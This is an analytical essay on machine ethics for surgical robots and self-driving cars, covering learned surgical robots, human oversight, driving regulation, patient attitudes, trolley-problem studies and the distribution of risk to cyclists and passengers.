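Formosa and Ryan think a self-driving car could make a better ethical decision than a human driver, even if nobody knows the final truth about ethics. In their example, a car must either hit a tree, killing its passenger, or hit a child. A human driver can only act on instinct, but a self-driving car may have time to take moral considerations into account. Calculating faster helps only if the car has the right considerations and accurate information about the likely injuries. Winfield concluded the opposite from his own experiments, calling it a fallacy that a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people.

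The two sides also disagree about the alcohol lock that traps a woman fleeing violence. Formosa and Ryan would rather have a machine that at least tried to judge what was right in her case than one that could not consider it. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, would never make the lock a moral agent, because its main purpose is everyone's safety and moral reasoning might interfere with that. Machine ethicists therefore disagree about which machines need ethics.

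The philosopher Erica Neely responds to the charge that the word "moral" deceives buyers by arguing that the major ethical theories do not require a moral agent to have feelings. Kant's theory, for instance, requires rationality. The Andersons agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that it is wrong to make vulnerable people think a robot has feelings for them. Fossa would drop the word "agent". These points answer most of the complaint, since a maker can describe what a machine takes into account without claiming that it cares.

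### Whether "safe" can do without moral judgement

To build safe machines instead of moral ones, someone must be able to say what "safe" means. This is fairly easy for a lift door. It should not close on anybody, and reopening it delays the other passengers by a few seconds. Engineers still have to decide how sensitive the sensor should be, but hardly anyone would dispute the aim.

Poulsen's example of an autonomous wheelchair is more complicated. The chair stops when its sensors detect something close ahead. It can also let an impatient user take over the controls and move more freely, but it locks them out and steers itself again if they are about to hit something or someone. Poulsen wants safety always to come first, with ethical considerations applied within the limits it sets. That order is itself a moral judgement, because it ranks physical safety above independence. The distance at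 which the chair takes over also determines how much independence the user gives up for a given reduction in risk.

Whether a driverless taxi is safe depends partly on how much risk is acceptable and how to share it among road users. Engineers can measure the chance of a collision, but they can't determine by measurement what chance is low enough, or whether a small benefit to one person justifies a small risk to another. Defenders of machine ethics are therefore right that safety depends on moral judgement. But Poulsen made that judgement for the wheelchair before anyone used it, so the chair only has to measure a distance.

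### Machines that learn their procedures

The argument from unforeseen situations was easier to resist when engineers wrote down most of what a robot did. Some newer surgical robots learn from examples instead. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that carries out part of a gallbladder removal. The name stands for Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (a transformer is a common type of neural network). The upper level of the robot's software produces instructions in words, either for the next task or to correct a mistake, and the lower level turns them into movements. The robot was trained and tested on a da Vinci system, which was already familiar hardware, but it operated without a surgeon moving the hand controls.

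The researchers, based mainly at Johns Hopkins University, trained the robot on videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers, according to GDN Online. They then tested it on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the body, and it succeeded on every one. Kim and colleagues report that it worked without human intervention, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* says that people gave "only routine help". The robot still made errors, and the upper level's corrective instructions helped it recover from them. Eight successes in a laboratory are impressive, but they cannot show how often the robot would fail in hundreds of living patients. If its true failure rate were 10%, it would still have a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

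GDN Online reported that Axel Krieger, who led the research, compared the robot to a self-driving car that could handle any road in any condition. Such a car would be level 5, one level above the driverless taxi. Krieger also said the work moved from robots that execute specific tasks to robots that truly understand surgical procedures. The test shows that the robot can adapt to differences in anatomy and correct its own mistakes, but not that it can judge what would be best for a patient.

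Experiments have since moved to living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations during operations on four rabbits. They trained a robot on the recordings and had it attempt appendix removals on four other rabbits. The robot completed three, cutting the tissue by electrosurgery, which heats it with a high-frequency current. In the fourth, a controller stopped the robot's arm at the handover because of the position of its joints, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

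The robot worked under a surgeon, who placed the instruments, told the software which phase the operation had reached and could take over at any moment. The researchers had built a program to identify the phase from the camera, but its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. They also required five conditions to be met before the robot could switch on the current, including a closed jaw on the cutting instrument and an interlock that the operator controlled. So the robot had learned its movements, but people had set the goal, the order of the phases and the conditions for the most dangerous action.

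Yee and colleagues also compared versions of the software in a simulator, retraining more or less of the network that processed the camera images. More retraining brought the software's predictions closer to the surgeon's recorded movements, reducing the average error from 0.152 to 0.142. But the share of runs in which an instrument strained too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%, a large difference even though each version had only 16 runs. Copying an expert more accurately can make a robot that learns less safe, so engineers who want reliable execution have to test the software while it controls the instruments.

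Machine learning is also being applied to the bone-cutting robots that best fit the older description. *ArthroCut* (2026) concerns a learned policy (the part of the software that selects the next action) for cutting bone in knee replacements. In driving, developers can train a network on recorded journeys to do some or all of the planner's work. If the recorded drivers usually pass cyclists at 1 metre, the car will probably learn to do much the same, although no engineer has chosen that distance or set a clearance weight. The developers then make part of the moral choice when they choose which drivers to copy.

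How well "preprogrammed" describes these machines depends on how much of the procedure people have fixed. The term fits the rabbit robot reasonably well, because the surgeon and the software's designers controlled the sequence and the robot supplied the movements. It fits SRT-H less well, because its software also selects the next instruction and the way to recover from an error. People still give a learned driving system its destination and traffic rules, but its method of choosing a path may not exist in any form they can read. Formosa and Ryan apply "preprogrammed" only to something like a robot following a single route, and would call a car autonomous if it can drive many routes without live control.

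The move to learning supports the premise about incomplete instructions, since engineers make it partly because they cannot write a rule for every organ or street. It also makes it harder for opponents to say that people have settled the trade-offs beforehand. Anyone could work out from the hand-written planner that 28 metres of progress would justify a close pass. With a learned planner, engineers would have to look for the threshold by testing the car, and it might change with the weather or the type of bicycle.

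But a machine can learn without weighing ethical considerations. Formosa and Ryan suggest that a network trained on ethical data might count as an explicit ethical agent, but neither surgical robot was trained on such data. A robot that copies a surgeon's caution near an artery may behave well without representing the patient's interest in staying alive. Byford warns that if engineers used machine learning to build a moral agent, they might be unable to find out why it made a decision. Explicit ethics would then lose one of the main advantages the Andersons claim for it, that people can inspect the machine's ethical principle.

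Reiter and colleagues say that Waymo's driverless cars already make immediate decisions about the safety of passengers and pedestrians, and they take the success of such systems as a sign that artificial moral agents are needed. The inference is doubtful. When the 2019 responses appeared, Winfield said that the only explicit ethical agents were a few laboratory prototypes, none of them an autonomous car. If cars without explicit ethics succeed, their success is at least some evidence that they can manage without it.

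### Bleeding during an automated step

Suppose a robot like SRT-H is separating a gallbladder from a living patient's liver when a blood vessel starts to bleed. The eight successful tests used organs outside the body, which do not normally bleed, so they are weak evidence of how the robot would handle this case. It could stop, which avoids new damage but lets the bleeding go on. It could continue, which might close the vessel quickly, though blood may hide what it is about to clip. Or it could call the surgeon, who can judge the whole situation, but this takes time.

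Suppose, for illustration, that a patient is losing 100 millilitres of blood a minute. If the surgeon is at the console and takes over within 10 seconds, the patient loses about 17 millilitres in the meantime. The robot should stop and call the surgeon, and a simple rule is enough to make it do so.

Now suppose the surgeon is away from the console and needs three minutes to return, during which the patient would lose 300 millilitres of blood. The robot could place a clip in 20 seconds, with a loss of about 33 millilitres, but there is a 2% chance that it would clip the bile duct by mistake, which could require another operation. Many healthy adults could tolerate losing the extra 267 millilitres or so, so waiting might be better for them. A patient who was already anaemic, or who had refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, might reasonably prefer the clip.

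To choose well, the robot would need to estimate the rate of bleeding, the surgeon's arrival time and its own chance of making a mistake. These are questions of fact, although the answers may be very uncertain. The robot would also need to know how bad each outcome would be for this patient, which depends partly on what the patient values. Both harms fall on the same person, whereas the main argument assumes a conflict between two people's interests. This case is closer to those in which Formosa and Ryan say safety conflicts with a patient's choices.

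The surgeon could still settle much of this beforehand by discussing it with the patient and then setting a maximum blood loss and a maximum acceptable risk of error. The robot would compare its estimates with those limits. Poulsen thinks it improbable that a surgical robot should ever be a moral agent, because ethical decisions could interrupt its main task and injure the patient. Preset limits avoid that problem, but they may not cover a third complication that occurs at the same time.

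A better robot might also remove the dilemma. Yang and colleagues suggest that during complications a robot could take over simple tasks, such as suctioning blood, so that the surgeon can concentrate on harder ones. In this case, the robot could clear the blood while it waited, so the surgeon would have a better view on arrival. For remote operations on blood vessels, they propose that the system should pause when it detects a fault and that local staff should learn when to intervene. Someone on site could then step in even if the specialist is in another city, although pausing during an emergency such as a stroke carries its own risk.

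These plans can work only if the robot first detects that something is wrong. In a chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015), Mark Waser argues that an ethical medical machine must recognise situations beyond its expertise that require a human specialist. The rabbit robot's software could not reliably identify which phase of the operation it was in, so it would be unreliable at assessing whether bleeding was normal for that phase. Ethical reasoning would not have corrected this mistake because it would have started from the wrong facts.

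The conflict between people could return if a hospital asked one surgeon to supervise two robots. If both patients started bleeding, each robot could correctly call for help, but the surgeon could attend to only one patient at a time, so someone would have to decide who came first. The hospital could write a triage rule for the robots to follow, or assign a surgeon to each patient and perform fewer operations.

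## The view that ethics belongs to designers, regulators and supervisors

Supporters of a third view think that people should make all the ethical decisions about surgical robots and self-driving cars openly and in advance, and that the machines should only carry them out. For example, when a hospital writes a triage rule for two robots whose patients may both start bleeding, the hospital makes the moral decision and the robots apply it. Supporters of this view agree with machine ethicists that a procedure embodies moral choices, such as how much room a taxi leaves a cyclist or how much blood a patient may lose before a robot acts.

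Supporters of this view also ask for more than reliable execution. A car that passes every cyclist at exactly 1 metre is reliable, but they think someone must choose that distance, be able to give reasons for it, and change it if the reasons turn out to be bad.

### Keeping people in the description

In *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008), Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued against treating machines as moral agents separate from the people who build and deploy them. They were answering the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who had argued that a computer can count as a moral agent at a suitable level of abstraction (a choice of which details to include in a description). If we describe a driverless taxi only by what it senses and does, it looks like an agent that acts on its own and adapts to its surroundings. Johnson and Miller object that this description leaves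 out the people who built the taxi and put it on the road. The same event can be accurately described as "the taxi decided to pass the cyclist" or "the company chose weights that make its taxis pass cyclists at 1 metre", but only the second description identifies someone the cyclist can complain to.

They recommend a way of describing machines, since they think society is still negotiating what independently acting computers are. Their argument does not show that any particular person was in control. Hundreds of engineers may have influenced one clearance weight, and it can be hard to hold any of them liable for an injury none of them foresaw.

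In *This "Ethical Trap" Is for Roboticists, Not Robots* (2017), Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky discuss Winfield's experiments with the robot and the hole. When two stand-ins for people headed for the hole at once, the robot sometimes dithered until both had fallen in, and the press described it as caught in an ethical trap. The three think the trap is for roboticists, who mislead the public if they suggest that such a machine makes ethical decisions. They argue that an ethical decision, unlike an ordinary choice between options, has to be part of how an agent develops ethical expertise. A person who fails to save someone may think about it for years and act differently next time. Winfield's robot compared predicted outcomes and followed its program, so the dithering was a design problem for its makers to fix. This condition might not exclude every future machine, since a robot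 that learned from its failures could meet at least part of it.

### Meaningful human control

People who are responsible for a machine need some real influence over what it does. Campaigners against autonomous weapons began calling for "meaningful human control" in about 2013. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, which they applied to driverless cars as well as weapons. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine to understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for the result.

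A milling robot that stops when the bone shifts is tracking the surgeon's reasons, because the surgeon approved the cut assuming the bone was in a particular place. It also meets the tracing condition if the surgeon knows how it can fail. A driverless taxi could meet both conditions too. Its planner would have to leave cyclists more room where its makers have reason to want that, such as on ice, and someone at the company would have to know how the planner weighs clearance against progress. But a person watching a screen with a stop button has no meaningful control if they can't tell when to press it.

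The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. A passenger who is late for a flight, the taxi company and the cyclist all have different reasons. Some engineers are developing software that checks a car's planned path against human reasons, but people still have to decide which reasons to include and how to rank them. For cars, much of that ranking comes from legislation.

### What the law requires of automated cars

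In 2017, the German transport ministry's ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first ethical guidelines on the subject from a government. When harm is unavoidable, "the protection of human life enjoys top priority", so a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The commission prohibited both "any distinction based on personal features" such as age or sex and the offsetting of one victim against another. Yet it added that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". An engineer could read this as permission to steer towards one person instead of five, or only as permission to reduce injuries across a whole fleet, before anyone knows who the victims would be. The commission concluded that nobody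 could program choices between one life and another in an "ethically unquestionable" way.

These rules were only advice, but Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made some of them binding for level 4 vehicles in approved areas. These vehicles must have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Engineers still have to decide how to treat the number of people at risk, the severity of their injuries and the uncertainty of the prediction.

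The same law requires the vehicle to obey ordinary traffic rules, which can be much more specific. German drivers must leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in town, and 2 metres outside it. The research planner described earlier would therefore have to discard the pass at 1 metre, however much progress it gained. But a pass at 1.5 metres is legal in town. If it again lasted a tenth of the predicted time, the clearance penalty would be 10 × 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.39 points, which about 20 metres of progress would cancel. The engineer's weights therefore still determine when the taxi waits instead of making a legal pass.

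Regulators can also define good driving by describing a model driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 systems on motorways, uses two such models to separate preventable crashes from the rest. The car has to avoid the preventable ones. The simpler model gives the driver 0.4 seconds to judge that another car is cutting in dangerously and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. At 60 km/h, that driver covers about 19 metres before the brakes come on. A computer can react sooner, but a car that only matched the model driver would still comply, so regulators were also choosing which crashes to tolerate when they set these reaction times.

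Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no such figures. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The wording resembles the test for careless driving, which compares a motorist with a competent and careful driver. In 2025, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what the principles should contain and how to measure cars against them. A careful driver would follow the Highway Code, which advises leaving at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at speeds up to 30 mph. But careful drivers differ in how long they will wait behind a cyclist on a narrow road, so an engineer has to choose how long the car will wait and defend that choice.

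A similarly worded international standard is on its way. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, such a system must not expose anyone to unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

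The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object within six months. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of those countries at 62, so 13 objections would block it. The United States, Canada and China are not in that agreement, but they voted to add the same rules to another agreement.

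GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must have their safety management audited and equip each vehicle to record safety data. The manufacturer therefore decides how its cars behave, and the authority judges whether the argument for that behaviour is sound. If only the manufacturer and the authority see the safety case, people will have made the moral choices in advance without public scrutiny.

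The draft regulation also has a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts were still revising the guidance on it in May 2026. A car that waits behind every cyclist takes little risk but may block the road, so the engineer has to balance caution against disruption.

EU law already has a comparable requirement. The type-approval rule for fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users. Engineers and approval authorities have to work out what "unreasonable" means, including whether a passenger's convenience can ever justify a small risk to a cyclist.

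### How surgeons keep control

Surgical robots have no equivalent of traffic law to govern how they cut. The surgeon decides what the robot may do for each patient by approving a plan, and can interrupt the robot while it works. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025), a review of 66 publications, identifies responsibility and control among its seven main topics.

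A physician can also keep approving steps after the operation has started. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a small robot that would travel through the womb to remove polyps or block the fallopian tubes. It would follow a route taken from an earlier scan, without anyone steering. But a physician would have to approve every irreversible step, such as cutting tissue or placing an implant, and could pause, redirect, abort or retrieve the robot at any time. In a sterilisation, the approval step would give the physician a last chance to stop before the patient permanently loses the ability to conceive naturally.

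İnam and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians and engineers about the design, which nobody has prototyped. The experts considered physician oversight essential, among other conditions. However, their briefing had already described the robot as working under a physician, so the interviews don't show whether they would have asked for oversight unprompted.

Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026), in *The robotic PIANO*, argue that a surgical robot's function can work well technically and still be unsafe if it is unclear who may stop it or recover from a failure. They propose that teams settle in advance who may start an action, veto it, hand it over and rescue the patient. These rights should not all belong to the surgeon. During heavy bleeding, a surgeon absorbed in the console view may try to keep control of tasks that an assistant beside the patient should take over at once.

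Marano and colleagues also want developers to accompany each gain in a robot's abilities with an operating domain, a way of representing uncertainty, a supervision plan and a way to hand over control safely. They have not tested this framework in practice. In the United States, the closest equivalent to a declared operating domain is the set of uses for which the FDA clears a device, but doctors may lawfully use the device for other purposes if they judge it appropriate. Software can keep a driverless taxi inside its approved area, but the limits on a surgical robot's use depend partly on the surgeon's judgment.

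### What patients want

Patients also have views on how much the surgeon should hand over to a robot. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 adults about future robots that could carry out parts of an operation without the surgeon's direct control. All had undergone surgery, with or without a robot, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The interviews usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes and combined open questions with ratings on five-point scales.

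Of the 50 patients, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such an operation. The share was 43% when the question was about the robot controlling the instruments (the paper's abstract gives 46%), and 14% when it was about decisions that could cause a disability. The remaining patients did not all refuse, because Wu and colleagues counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness.

Nearly all the patients wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the process, and all expected the surgeon to be in the room. But 38% were content for the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments, and 32% over considering the patient's preferences. The 32% is surprising because the patients valued surgeons for their empathy and doubted that robots could match it. One woman said she would ride in an autonomous car but did not necessarily want a fully autonomous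 robot operating on her under anaesthesia.

The patients also wanted to make an informed choice. Almost all (98%) said they would need to know how the surgeon would use the robot, and 74% said they would need to know how the surgeon would handle a system failure. Some compared this to being told that a trainee will take part in the operation.

The study took place at a single hospital and asked patients about a hypothetical operation. The interviewers also began by describing several benefits of the technology, which may have made patients more likely to say they were willing to have the operation. The patients' preferences support leaving moral decisions to the surgeon, but they cannot show whether a surgeon's supervision makes the operation safer.

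### When the rules run out

Machine ethicists object that no set of rules written in advance can cover every situation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but the people who wrote it may never have thought about roller skates. A broad standard such as "careful and competent" applies to situations nobody imagined, but someone still has to interpret it. A court can do that months after a crash, whereas the car has to act immediately, using weights that engineers may have chosen with other situations in mind.

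Defenders can reply that the machine should pass unfamiliar cases to a person. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and a self-driving taxi can get past only by crossing a solid line. Under the German law of 2021, the taxi must stop safely and propose possible manoeuvres to a technical supervisor, who may be in a distant control room and who decides whether to approve one. This keeps the decision to break a traffic rule with a person, but it works only when there is time to stop and ask, which there isn't in the last second before a collision. A stationary taxi can also do harm if it is blocking an ambulance.

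People can also revise the rules as they learn more. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars, so a problem in one city could lead to a change everywhere, although the change would come too late for anyone already injured.

In some fast and unfamiliar situations, therefore, nobody has approved the outcome. A machine with ethical principles would not necessarily do better, because its makers would also have chosen those principles without foreseeing the case. If the planner is hand-written rather than learned, engineers can at least inspect its weights in advance.

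### When the supervisor cannot step in

The other objection is that a supervisor who rarely has to act may be unable to when needed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. People also lose skills they don't use, and an operator who takes over only in the hardest cases gets little practice.

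Patients in the Vanderbilt study had the same worry. One imagined a surgeon who had relied on the robot until something went wrong, and asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Wu and colleagues consider the concern justified and cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Polish doctors in that study found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before they started using an AI aid. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall, and spotting growths is a different skill from operating.

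One answer is to rely less on constant attention. A surgeon who approves a cutting plan or the placement of an implant decides at a known moment, with time to think. This works for choices people can foresee, but someone still has to notice unexpected problems between approvals.

Lawmakers have tried to divide the work between driver and car just as clearly. The rules for driver-assistance systems published on EUR-Lex require the driver to supervise at all times, and only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage. Under UN Regulation 157, a level 3 car that signals its driver to take over must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The driver is therefore not the only safeguard, but the car must keep driving safely during that time.

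The German law also requires the vehicle to reject any manoeuvre ordered by the technical supervisor that would endanger people, and to bring itself to a safe stop. The vehicle can override the supervisor only because legislators decided beforehand that it should in such cases.

Practice can help too. Marano and colleagues describe a simulation in which 30 staff rehearsed detaching a robot from a patient in an emergency. The staff were better prepared afterwards, though the study did not establish any benefit to patients. A hospital could also have its surgeons perform some operations by hand to keep up their skills. If the robot were more accurate, the patients in those operations would face slightly more risk so that later patients had a surgeon who could take over. The hospital would have to decide whether to tell the patients facing that risk.

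## Whether surgery and driving leave moral choices to the machine

If people have made every moral choice before a robot starts work, the robot only has to carry out their decisions. If some choices remain, either the machine makes them or its design settles them without anyone noticing. Philosophers and psychologists studying self-driving cars have looked for such choices mainly in trolley cases.

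### Crashes with two possible victims

The philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a car that must swerve into either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and will kill both if it goes straight. Some people would spare the girl because she has more life ahead of her. But the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, forbids its members to discriminate by age, so an engineer who followed its code could not program the car to prefer either victim. Letting the car kill both seems worse than choosing one. Choosing at random would save one of them, but nobody would have considered the reasons for saving either.

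Lin accepts that such cases may be rare, but he doubts that engineers can avoid them by making the car brake or hand control back to a person. Hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a lorry close behind. Some simulator experiments suggest that drivers who have been reading or napping need up to 40 seconds to understand the traffic again, while a typical emergency allows one or two.

He concludes that cars need rules for choosing between crashes, and that a rule to minimise injuries is not enough. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably do less harm, but a car programmed to do that would penalise people for protecting themselves.

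In another example, a car on a cliff road meets a school bus carrying 28 children and a driver. A collision would give each of the 30 people involved a one in three chance of dying, so the expected number of deaths is 10. Driving off the cliff would kill only the car's passenger. A car that minimised expected deaths would therefore sacrifice the passenger, who might never have known that the car could do this. A human driver might make the same sacrifice, but voluntarily. Lin also holds programmers to a higher standard than drivers, because a driver reacts in panic while a programmer has months to think.

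### What people want from the car

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked whether people would accept a car that might sacrifice its passenger. They ran six online surveys of US residents, each with 182 to 451 participants. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Another survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

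Participants were less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 21 with a law requiring cars to minimise casualties and 59 without one.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people want everyone else's car to minimise deaths but their own car to protect them. Etzioni and Etzioni quote Lin as saying that people "want a car that looks after them". A law could solve the dilemma, but it might lead to more deaths if it put buyers off a technology that prevented many ordinary crashes.

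The survey respondents were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and may not represent the American public. The surveys also took place in 2015, when very few people had ridden in a driverless car, and measured only what people said they would buy. The dilemma is different for a taxi because the company buys the car, but passengers could still avoid a company that put their safety second.

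*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put similar questions to a much larger public. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a driverless car that could not avoid a crash, for example because its brakes had failed. The car would kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters, and spare the other. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 dilemmas in a row.

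The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six were the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car would have to swerve to spare the characters. Varying these factors together let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

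The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had to choose one group or the other, and they spared the young over the old about three times in four, a gap of 49 percentage points. They also preferred executives to homeless people, though less strongly. Few people would want engineers to act on that preference, so a majority alone, however large, cannot show how a car should behave. German law bars cars from acting even on the popular preference for the young.

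Opinion also varied among the 130 countries that Awad and colleagues grouped into three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan and Indonesia, and much stronger in a "Southern" one that includes Latin America and France. The sample was self-selected, so these averages may not represent whole populations. Visitors to the website also knew exactly who would die, information no real car would have.

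### Whether trolley cases are the right test

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that engineers face a different problem from the bystander in a trolley case. The bystander decides alone and on the spot, knowing what each action will cause. Many people decide in advance how a car will behave, and engineers have only probabilities to work with. Trolley cases also leave out moral and legal responsibility, which may matter a great deal if, for example, one of the possible victims caused the emergency.

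The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich sees a tension in the idea of a car that has too little control to avoid a crash but enough to select its victim. He also thinks that people who use trolley cases look for a moral answer when they need a political one. People who disagree about ethics still share the roads, so they need rules that even those who would have chosen differently can accept.

He would rather study ordinary situations, such as a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility or a left turn across oncoming traffic. These happen constantly, and the same software may handle them in thousands of cars. If that software rushes through crossings, it can endanger people across a whole city, rather than only those on one driver's route.

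Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the least risky action is always to brake in a straight line, given how little the car would know and how braking and tyre grip work. Part of the reason is that braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. On a dry road, a car using all its grip to brake might stop from 50 km/h in about 12 metres. If steering takes 60% of the available grip, 80% is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles and combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The stopping distance grows to about 15 metres, so a swerving car may hit somebody at a higher speed than if it had only braked.

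In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) reaches a similar rule for a different reason. He argues that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He thinks this holds even if it is right for a bystander to divert a trolley from five people towards one, because road users have moral and legal responsibilities that the people on the tracks do not. Better sensors or tyres would not affect this argument, though they might weaken Davnall's.

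Engineers can program both rules in advance, so they suit a machine that only has to execute its procedure reliably. But both have moral drawbacks. For example, a car that never swerved towards a bystander would sometimes hit several people when it could have hit one, while most visitors to the Moral Machine website wanted cars to spare the larger group.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends trolley cases against four objections: that they will not happen, that they differ morally from real crashes, that cars cannot deliberate in the way the cases require, and that the cases address the wrong question. Rarity is a weak objection, because engineers have to decide how a car will respond to a rare emergency before it happens.

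Trolley cases can also help by isolating one consideration at a time. If it is wrong for a car to spare a younger person over an older one when death is certain, it also seems wrong for the car to give older pedestrians less room when death is only possible. Trolley cases can therefore rule out some ways of treating people, but they cannot determine how much room a cyclist should get or how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk.

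### Risk in ordinary traffic

Most driving involves harm that is possible but unlikely, and a car's position on the road affects who is exposed to it. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call this a continuous trolley problem. For example, a car travelling between two other vehicles can move gradually away from one and towards the other. Krügel and Uhl argue that a simple rule such as hitting the brakes does not remove the ethical question, because the car is already distributing risk before any emergency occurs.

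Engineers usually define risk as probability multiplied by severity, which here runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for death. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist at three distances. Moving further from the cyclist takes the car further into the oncoming lane, where a collision is more likely to hurt its occupants. The numbers in this example are invented. A collision with the cyclist has a severity of 0.8, and one that hurts the occupants has a severity of 0.3. The table gives the risk per million passes.

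| Path | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to the occupants | Total risk | Risk to whoever is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Middle | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Wide | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

A car that minimises total risk takes the middle path. A car that minimises the risk to its occupants passes close to the cyclist. A car that minimises the risk to whoever is worse off takes the wide path. A car could follow any of these paths to the centimetre every time, so an engineer cannot use reliability to choose between them.

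Each rule has an argument in its favour. Minimising the total counts an injury equally whoever suffers it. Many of the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed wanted the car to protect its occupants when they imagined buying one, though here that rule exposes the cyclist to more than ten times the occupants' risk. Helping whoever is worse off prevents a car from putting most of the danger on one person, even when putting it there would slightly lower the total.

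The differences look tiny for a single pass but add up across a fleet. If a company's cars passed cyclists 10 million times a year, the middle path would lead to 20 collisions with cyclists and 20 that hurt occupants. The wide path would lead to 10 and 50, so by choosing it the company would avoid 10 collisions with cyclists but cause 30 more that hurt occupants, whose injuries would generally be less serious than the cyclists'.

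The choice also depends on how the engineer measures severity. If the engineer set the severity of the occupants' injuries at 0.25 instead of 0.3, the total risk would be 2.1 for the middle path and 2.05 for the wide one, so minimising it would mean taking the wide path. No medical fact determines exactly how many broken wrists are as bad as one death.

Suppose the company minimises total risk but gives its passengers extra weight. With a weight of five, the middle path scores 1.6 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.6 and the close path 3.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.7, so the car still takes the middle path. With a weight of six, the scores are 5.2 and 5.0, and the car moves closer to the cyclist. Someone watching these passes could not tell whether the company valued its passengers as much as cyclists or five times as much. They would have to see the weights or watch the car in other situations.

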